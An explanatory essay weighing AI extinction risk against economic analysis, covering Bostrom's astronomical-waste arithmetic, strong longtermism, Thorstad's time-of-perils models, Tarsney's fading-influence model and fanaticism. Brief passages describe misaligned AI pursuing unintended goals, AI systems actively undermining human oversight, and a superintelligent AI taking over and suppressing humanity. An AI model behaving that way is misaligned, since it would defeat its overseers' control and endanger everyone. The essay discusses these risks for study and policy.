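# Should the risk of extinction dominate the analysis of AI, and are economic models that leave it out useful?

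## The question and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) ask what it will do to growth, wages and the ownership of wealth, while others ask whether humanity will survive it. They disagree about how much weight to give the possibility of human extinction relative to everything else, and about whether economic models that assume survival are useful.

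At the turn of 2026, for example, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that once machines can do all human work, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at that moment or to their heirs, whom Patel pictured "controlling all the galaxies". Within days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, and others complained that the pair had asked who will own the galaxies but not whether humans will survive.

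### Priority and method

That complaint combines two questions. The first is whether extinction-scale outcomes should dominate what people study and fund. An extinction-scale outcome is human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable size, such as a permanent loss of human control. People who answer yes often start from strong longtermism, the view that the best acts today are those with the best effects on the far future. AlgorithmWatch's critical briefing *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes longtermism as giving more weight to the probability of human extinction than to a present-day improvement such as building a hospital.

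The answer can also be a matter of degree. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a search for neglected problems of human-level AI that are "in the same ballpark of importance" as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Extinction would then be one of several high priorities. Priority only matters where goals compete. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), thought that growth and safety compete less often than thought experiments suggest, because better institutions improve both growth and stability. He granted that they will sometimes conflict, and offered no rule for those cases.

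The other question is whether we can learn anything from an economic model that leaves extinction out. This is separate from whether extinction should take priority. A neurologist may think preventing deaths from stroke is the most urgent task in medicine and still study how survivors regain their speech. Nobody takes that study as a claim that most patients survive. It would be much less useful, though, if almost nobody survived, or if whatever determined who survived also changed how they recovered.

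Answering yes or no to each question gives four positions, and all of them are coherent.

Someone who expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity by default may put extinction first and call economic models that omit it worthless. Simon Lermen comes close to this view in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). Lermen thinks that human survival is already fragile, and that property rights, which depend on it, are even more so.

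Mowshowitz also puts survival first but finds some use in the models. He says the world Trammell and Patel describe would not last, then accepts their premises for the sake of argument in the rest of his post and calls the discussion "still worth having".

A labour economist who sees extinction as one risk among many might deny it priority and keep using models that leave it out. Brian Albrecht, an economist whom Mowshowitz quotes, would agree at least on method. He admits he has no good intuition about galaxies in a thousand years, so he thinks it reasonable to build from the basics.

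One can also answer no to both questions for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Seb Krier, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, finds long-range predictions interesting but rarely informative enough to act on, because so many assumptions have to hold at once. Jan Kulveit (2026) objects in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that most economic models of a world with advanced AI assume human consumers whose preferences are stable and their own.

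### AGI, misaligned AI and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, but exact definitions differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require AI to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which an AI could reach while falling short of the best mathematicians. For the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), AGI means that computing power can perform every economically valuable job.

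Trammell and Patel assume what they call full automation, in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and are abundant. This is broader than automating cognitive work because it includes physical tasks such as laying bricks, so it requires capable robots as well as AGI.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The cause can be mundane. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had worked just as well as going to the coin. Whose intentions count depends on the context. For example, an AI that faithfully helps one person seize power is aligned with that person but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

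Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive one, where people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions, even though no system resists them.

Permanent loss of control over AI is different from extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and even the impossible cases do not always end in extinction. People might live on in a dystopia or at the margins of a world that AI runs. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control, for instance if someone used an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Extinction would kill around eight billion people and permanent loss of control might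 kill none, but nobody could undo either. The term existential risk covers both, since it means the chance of an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

### Probability, time and money

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A health programme with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of ten lives, the same as a programme that is certain to save ten. People disagree about whether the two are equally good.

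Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and keeping control of AI, and that if it does, wages have a 60% chance of falling. The conditional probability of falling wages is 60%, and the probability that humanity survives and keeps control and wages fall is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Conditional analysis concerns the 60%. It works out what follows if a premise holds, without asserting the premise. Trammell and Patel say they are exploring "what follows if we accept" a certain picture of capital and automation.

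Economic models that leave out extinction usually assume more than survival. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander considers the possibility that AI will change things so much that property loses all meaning, even if everyone survives.

People also use conditional reasoning to make plans. A commenter on the online essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* advises savers to mostly ignore scenarios in which everyone dies soon, unless those scenarios are more likely than not. A 10% chance that nobody will be left to spend the money reduces the expected benefit of a saved dollar by only a tenth, but a 90% chance reduces it by nine-tenths, and spending now looks much better.

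The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year, if it has not happened already. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for *t* years is 0.99 raised to the power *t*, which is about 90% for ten years and 37% for a hundred. The rate can also change over time. If the danger lasted only five years, at 3% a year, humanity would have an 86% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, however long the safe period afterwards.

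The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future benefits. At 3%, a $100 benefit counts for about $97 if it arrives in a year and about $5 if it arrives in a century. Economists discount for several reasons. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. They also may not exist. A constant 1% chance of extinction each year reduces expected future benefits almost exactly as much as a 1% discount rate does.

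Economists write "utility" for the benefit a person gets from consumption, and the curvature of utility describes how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. A common formula for the utility of consuming an amount *c* is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where a larger γ (gamma) means stronger curvature. At γ = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm of *c* in its place. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same benefit, so going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. At γ = 2 the benefit runs out much faster. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $20,000 to unlimited wealth. The choice of γ therefore says a great deal about how much danger a person should accept for the sake of getting richer.

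Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

### Economic models with and without extinction

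An economic growth model is a set of equations for how much an economy produces and how that amount changes over time. In the textbook version output comes from labour, capital and technology. Labour is people's work. Capital is everything else productive, from scissors to data centres. Technology sets how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. One standard form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

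where *Y* is output, *A* technology, *K* capital and *L* labour, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that governs how much capital matters. With α at one third, doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the extra machines run short of people to work them. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

AGI removes that shortage because machines can then do the work too. In Restrepo's model, growth comes from expanding computing power, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income tends to zero. That share can shrink even if pay does not fall. If wages stay at $60 while total income rises from $100 to $6,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 1%.

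The textbook equation has no term for the chance that *L* drops to zero next year. An economist who applies it to a future with AGI assumes that people survive, and usually that they still own the capital and that courts and governments still work. Some economists state these assumptions and others don't, but in both cases the model leaves out extinction.

In a model that includes extinction, choices can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Such a model might assume that faster AI development adds two percentage points to yearly growth and half a percentage point to the yearly hazard rate. The discount rate and the curvature of utility then help determine whether the extra growth is worth the extra risk.

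Every model leaves something out, and most omissions do no harm. The harmful ones involve what Kulveit and others call a crucial consideration, one that could reverse a conclusion if the analyst took it into account. Kulveit gives the example of an analysis that assumes away ten crucial considerations, where the usual assumption about each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power). That figure depends on the assumptions being independent, and it would be 60% if they were either all right or all wrong. Kulveit accepts narrow models whose authors mark clearly where they apply, but objects when people present them as forecasts of the world as a whole.

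## The argument that extinction outweighs ordinary outcomes

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

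Counting only deaths supports the majority view that going from peace to the 99% war is worse than going from that war to extinction. With today's population of about eight billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million. But those 80 million could have descendants. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (ten thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.86 seconds). The argument assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they never recovered, the 99% war would already have destroyed most of what Parfit cared about.

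Parfit expected two kinds of people to agree with his ranking. Classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness, would count the happiness of everyone who might have lived. Others care little about the sum but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret the achievements that nobody would be left to make. So one can accept the ranking without being a utilitarian, though the numbers that later authors attached to it are harder to accept on non-utilitarian grounds.

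### Astronomical waste

Unlike Parfit, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many people might live in the future, including well beyond Earth.

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10^13 stars. He assumed that a very advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives. Bostrom converted this to about 10^29 lives a second, rounded up from about 3 × 10^28, since a century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds. For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, he also imagined ten billion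 biological humans around each star, and correctly calculated that each second of delay would then lose more than 10^13 lives.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although they seem to favour rushing ahead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of risk that it never happens. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reckoning, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than a millionth of one percentage point and had no other drawbacks.

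For utilitarians who count all possible lives equally, safety matters more than speed. Bostrom accepted that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry, because those people age during any delay.

The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss caused by delay, but many people now use it for the loss caused by extinction. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* describes this shift.

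### One millionth of one percentage point

Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed that the argument works without leaving Earth. Suppose the planet stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people. That allows 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^−6 × 10^−2, or 10^−8. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much therefore saves, in expectation,

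10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

which is 100 million. Bostrom's own wording, "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives", matches.

Bostrom's next calculation contains an error. He takes an estimate of 10^52 lives for a future of digital minds, gives it only a 1% chance of being right, and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−20. The product is 10^50 × 10^−20, or 10^30 lives. Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20, so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error would only strengthen his argument. But if an error that large doesn't change anyone's mind, the dispute is about whether this kind of multiplication is a sound guide to choice, and hardly about the exact figures.

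Bostrom drew from this argument a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, he counted permanent stagnation and a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing as existential catastrophes. He limited the rule to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he granted that there are other moral ends. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), reject maxipok even for people who take the long view, because they think we can greatly improve the far future in other ways.

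### Strong longtermism

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the most careful version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

Greaves and MacAskill defend a claim about value and a claim about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting about a hundred years from now) and does much more good there than in the near future. They mean decisions about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and about what career a person should choose.

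Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of what we do now often fade, so they look for what they call persistent states, conditions that the world stays in for a very long time once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest case. An action that makes extinction less likely has effects that last as long as humanity would otherwise have survived.

They then compare costs. For the near term, they use malaria bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far term, they give three estimates of the expected number of future people. The most restricted, 10^14, assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as some mammal species last. The other two, 10^18 and 10^24, allow some probability of space settlement or digital minds. Scenarios with very large populations dominate this sort of average. A 50% chance that there will be no future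 people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of 10^18 people adds 10^16, a hundred times the restricted estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill arrive at these figures for the lives, or equivalent benefit, that $100 buys in expectation:

| Use of $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
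| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years. They consider this very cautious, since the expert estimates they cite run from 1% to 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and spending $100 would lower it by 10^−12. Multiplying 10^−12 by 10^14 lives gives 100 lives per $100.

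On the restricted estimate, only AI safety work saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids and price telescopes, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. If we replace both the 0.1% and the 1% with 0.001%, AI safety work saves 0.001 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, fewer than bednets do. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. So for anyone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds, the case depends on a judgement about AI.

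The AI catastrophes they describe need not involve extinction. In one, a superintelligent AI takes over and eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses such an AI to crush all opposition, then hands power to a successor AI with the same goals. Either way, the future could still hold enormous numbers of beings, many of them digital, and the catastrophe would affect how well their lives go. The case for working on AI therefore depends less on the controversial idea that it is bad if possible people never exist.

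The claim about duty is that, in the same important decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future. This does not follow from the claim about value alone, because most people think they may sometimes favour their own projects over the greater good, and that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a principle that people ought to take a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the option breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They point out that in wartime many people accept that they must give up luxuries and even time with their families, and that sending a donation to a different charity is a much smaller sacrifice. They deny that the principle would excuse atrocities like those of the French Revolution, because serious moral rules still hold and there is nearly always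 another way to get the same long-term benefit.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that lives count about equally whenever people live them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on its date. If we discount future welfare itself at 1% a year, Bostrom's 10^16 lives on Earth are worth about as much as one billion lives today, and his 100 million saved lives shrink to ten. Most moral philosophers reject that kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

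Some reasons to prevent extinction do not require adding up possible lives. Bostrom mentions a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us and loyalty to projects that generations share, such as science and the arts. These reasons make extinction very bad, but they do not make it as bad as losing 10^16 lives, so they cannot support the same calculation.

The argument also depends on the future being large and good in expectation. Humanity must survive later dangers as well as the present one. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a year, we could expect to last only about another century, however long the Earth stays habitable. Future lives must also be worth living on balance. Someone who expects more misery than happiness could conclude that extinction would be better than survival.

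The argument also requires that people can reduce the risk and know which actions would do so. A project that is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount has an expected value of zero, however high the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill think this is too pessimistic a view of AI safety research, but some critics are less sure.

Finally, the argument requires us to weigh tiny changes in probability by expected value. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18 people. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. They consider this one of the most likely places for their argument to fail.

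The charge of fanaticism worries them less when a whole society is choosing. By their estimate, spending $1 billion cuts the risk from AI by one in 100,000. That is ten times the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. But a person who gives $10,000 changes the probability of catastrophe by only one in ten billion, and few everyday decisions depend on a probability that small.

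### From the largest loss to the next dollar

Even if all of that is right and extinction is by far the worst thing that could happen, it doesn't follow that we should work on preventing it first. To decide where to spend an extra hour or dollar, we need to know what it would achieve, as well as how bad each outcome would be.

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the size of a problem, or its scale, is one consideration among four. The others are how neglected the problem is, how solvable it is and how well the person suits the work. One can also write the comparison, leaving out personal fit, as a product:

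good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The size of the loss affects only one term, the good done per 1% of the problem solved. The other two terms can be small enough to offset a large value for this one.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million left to give. One applicant runs a $50 billion programme against an extinction threat that would prevent 10^16 future lives. The programme already has every instrument it can use, so the money would buy a fourth backup. This would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100 trillion, saving 100 lives in expectation. The other applicant treats a disease that will kill a million people, and could save 250 of them with the $1 million. Treating the disease is the better use of the money, even though extinction would involve ten billion times as many lives.

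The programme as a whole might be the best investment anyone ever made. If its first $1 million lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion, that money saved ten million lives in expectation. But the foundation is paying for the last $1 million, which may lower the probability by less.

To match the 250 lives, the extinction project would need to lower the risk by only 2.5 in 100 trillion. Because the required reduction is so small, people who do this arithmetic often favour extinction projects. But nobody can measure an effect of that size, and for many projects it is hard to be confident even that the work lowers the risk rather than raising it.

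Each extra dollar spent on reducing existential risk also does less good as total spending rises. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give a stylised example in which the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing this risk, about $1 billion a year, and returns are logarithmic, so doubling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. If the next dollar currently does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal budget is less than 1% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal budget is about 71%, which leaves around $3,600 a year per person for everything else.

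Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at ten to one or less and others at 10,000 to one or more. So people who agree on every moral premise can still disagree about whether reducing existential risk deserves a small line in the budget or most of the world economy. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument depends on how neglected the work is. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI safety and policy spent under $30 million a year on them. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world income already went to the best long-term projects.

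Ordinary projects can also change humanity's odds of survival. Bostrom argued that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. Greaves and MacAskill left such effects out of their bednet figure, and they allow that bednets might be the best thing for the far future, though they doubt it. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that better schools could reduce existential risk by producing better-informed voters and more capable scientists. They find it unclear whether faster economic growth would raise or lower the risk.

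Most decisions are not choices between causes. In Greaves and Tarsney's example, a transport minister cannot give the transport budget to AI safety researchers because the courts or other parts of the government would stop it. The usual argument for longtermism applies to philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers. It also applies to an economist deciding what to work on for the next ten years, but it does not settle whether that economist's models need to include extinction.

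## Objections to letting extinction set the priorities

The case for putting extinction first rests on multiplying a small change in risk by the value of a very long future. Critics doubt that the future will be that long, that our influence reaches far into it, that we should multiply at all when the probabilities are tiny, and that anyone knows how likely AI is to cause extinction. Others accept the multiplication but think it favours improving how the future goes if humanity survives over reducing the risk of extinction.

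### A danger that never passes

Many people who give extinction priority also think the risk is high. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) showed that these two views can conflict, though they seem to support each other. If the risk stays high century after century, humanity probably won't last long whatever we do now, so preventing extinction this century does less good. Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning and counts future lives in full, so longtermists cannot dismiss his result by rejecting his ethics.

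In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If we survive, we get *v* for this century plus v(1−r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

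(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

and *r* has dropped out.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth v/0.2, or five centuries of value. Halving this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, which adds a tenth of that value, or half a century. If the risk is 2% a century, surviving is worth fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk raises our chance by only one percentage point, which again adds half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century of value in either case.

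One century is still a lot. If it holds ten billion lives, halving the risk saves five billion in expectation. But this is far from Bostrom's 10^16 lives, and counting so few future lives greatly shrinks the advantage that Greaves and MacAskill found for AI safety over bednets. They estimated that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^−12. If surviving this century is worth only five centuries of ten billion lives each, that $100 saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as it would if spent on bednets. By contrast, on their most restricted estimate, AI safety saved 4,000 times as many lives as bednets.

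Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions, the figure is about 60. With cubic growth and a risk of only 0.2% a century, the figure is 75 million, so rapid growth helps the argument most when the risk is low. Even lasting protection adds too little to support the argument. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every century forever is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

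The argument for putting extinction first still works if the danger eventually passes. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the period between inventing dangerous technologies and learning to control them the "time of perils". The table uses Thorstad's formula for such a period to show the gain from halving a 20% risk this century, as in the earlier example. Gains are in multiples of the value of one century.

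| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 0.5 |

Reducing the risk of extinction this century has a very large benefit only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, we will almost certainly die out before it ends, so halving the risk in the first century hardly matters.

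Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting that much safety that soon. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad thinks unity wouldn't reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it began to care about everyone, and he thinks the risk needs to fall by a much larger factor. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century. A misaligned AI or an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall disputes Thorstad's treatment of space, but also suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

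AI itself might end the danger within decades, if a single AI system or government gained overwhelming power and used it to manage every later threat. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote. It is the most important reply where AI is concerned, but it is not entirely comforting, because anything powerful enough to keep the risk below 0.1% for a thousand centuries could also deprive people of control for that long, which would itself be an extinction-scale outcome.

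Thorstad's result shows how much of the case for giving priority to extinction depends on the hope of lasting safety, but even a modest chance of lasting safety can still support that case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that extinction risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about ten centuries, which is twenty times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant.

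### Influence that fades

The effects of what we do now may fade even if humanity survives. A charter that protects a right for a century may be gone in a thousand years, or people might have secured the same right without it. Forecasts also become less reliable over longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead.

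*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Christian Tarsney, 2023) models this fading. In its example, a foundation has $1 million to spend on either public health in poor countries or preventing existential catastrophes. Tarsney estimates from charity evaluators' figures that the health programme would buy 10,000 years of healthy life.

For the other option, he starts with a deliberately low guess that humanity could surely raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in those thousand years. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10^−14.

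Tarsney counts only benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now, and they last until a later event cancels them. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we saved, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take our place if we had died out, so that our survival no longer made a difference. If such events happen at a steady yearly rate, the benefit lasts on average for one divided by that rate. At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, that is 10,000 years.

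If people never leave the solar system, we can do the calculation by hand. Tarsney assumes that Earth keeps producing six billion years of healthy life each year. The expected benefit is

2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 ÷ yearly rate = 0.00012 ÷ yearly rate

and it exceeds 10,000 only if the rate is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event in 80 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might evolve more often than that.

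The result is different if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they start in a thousand years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and support an average of 300 million people per star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so lasting longer is much more valuable. The table shows how many times as much good the foundation's $1 million does if spent on preventing catastrophe rather than on the health programme.

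| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

With settlement, preventing catastrophe is the better choice if the rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event in 7,400 years. The 20% risk per century in Thorstad's example is about 0.22% a year, roughly 16 times that threshold. On these assumptions, the future must be much safer than many people think the present is for preventing catastrophe to be the better choice.

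But much of this depends on the guess of 2 × 10^−14. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times as much. If averting a catastrophe this century also means humanity is still around in a thousand years, their estimate raises the threshold without settlement to 0.6% a year. Even Thorstad's 20% a century, or about 0.2% a year, is well below that. People who agree about how quickly influence fades will therefore still disagree about priorities if they disagree about what $1 million achieves.

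Tarsney argues that we shouldn't settle on one value for the rate. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one in a thousand that the rate will be as low as one in a million. That gives a one-in-a-million chance of a payoff 47 million times as large as the health programme's, so preventing catastrophe is still 47 times as good. If we add a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will use the energy of whole stars to run digital minds, preventing catastrophe is at least 100 billion times as good.

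One of Tarsney's anonymous reviewers would have given such scenarios a probability as low as 10^−1000, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney finds that overconfident but concedes that the judgement is partly subjective. He concludes that longtermism survives his challenge if we simply maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that this may be only because of outcomes whose joint probability is around 10^−18 or less.

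### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a guaranteed good. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is so large that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for sure.

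Giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one sounds absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how easily we can end up doing it. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and you accept. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and you keep accepting. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

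Each swap seemed like a good deal, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that only three responses are possible. We can be reckless and say that the last ticket is better than the first. We can be timid and say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, would justify a slightly lower chance of getting it. Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

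Timidity has odd consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how much value the world can contain. The value of helping people today then depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and therefore on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies or in ancient Egypt. It would be strange if the decision to fund a hospital depended on how many ancient Egyptians had good lives.

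Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But if we describe outcomes in enough detail, all of them fall below it. A 50% chance of ten more happy years covers countless slightly different decades, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas consider fixing this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but they think that leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity.

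Wilkinson argues that these consequences are worse than accepting fanaticism. He also doubts that we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one-in-100 chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million. Philosophers still dispute the arguments for fanaticism. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examined two of the main ones, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defended the Egyptian one against objections from Russell and others.

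If Wilkinson is right, we can't reject an action merely because it is unlikely to succeed. But we still need some reason to think that it makes the good outcome more likely.

The problem is much smaller if the risk is several per cent. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone this century, and a large international programme could reduce that to 4%. Tarsney proposes a rough test of how fanatical a choice is, based on how much of the probability of extreme outcomes we would have to ignore before we changed our minds. The answer is about 10^−18 on his most cautious numbers, compared with about 1% for the international programme.

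Each donor or researcher still changes the risk only slightly. If 100,000 people work on the programme and together raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, each adds one ten-millionth on average. But if all of them refused because their own share was too small to count, the whole percentage point would be lost.

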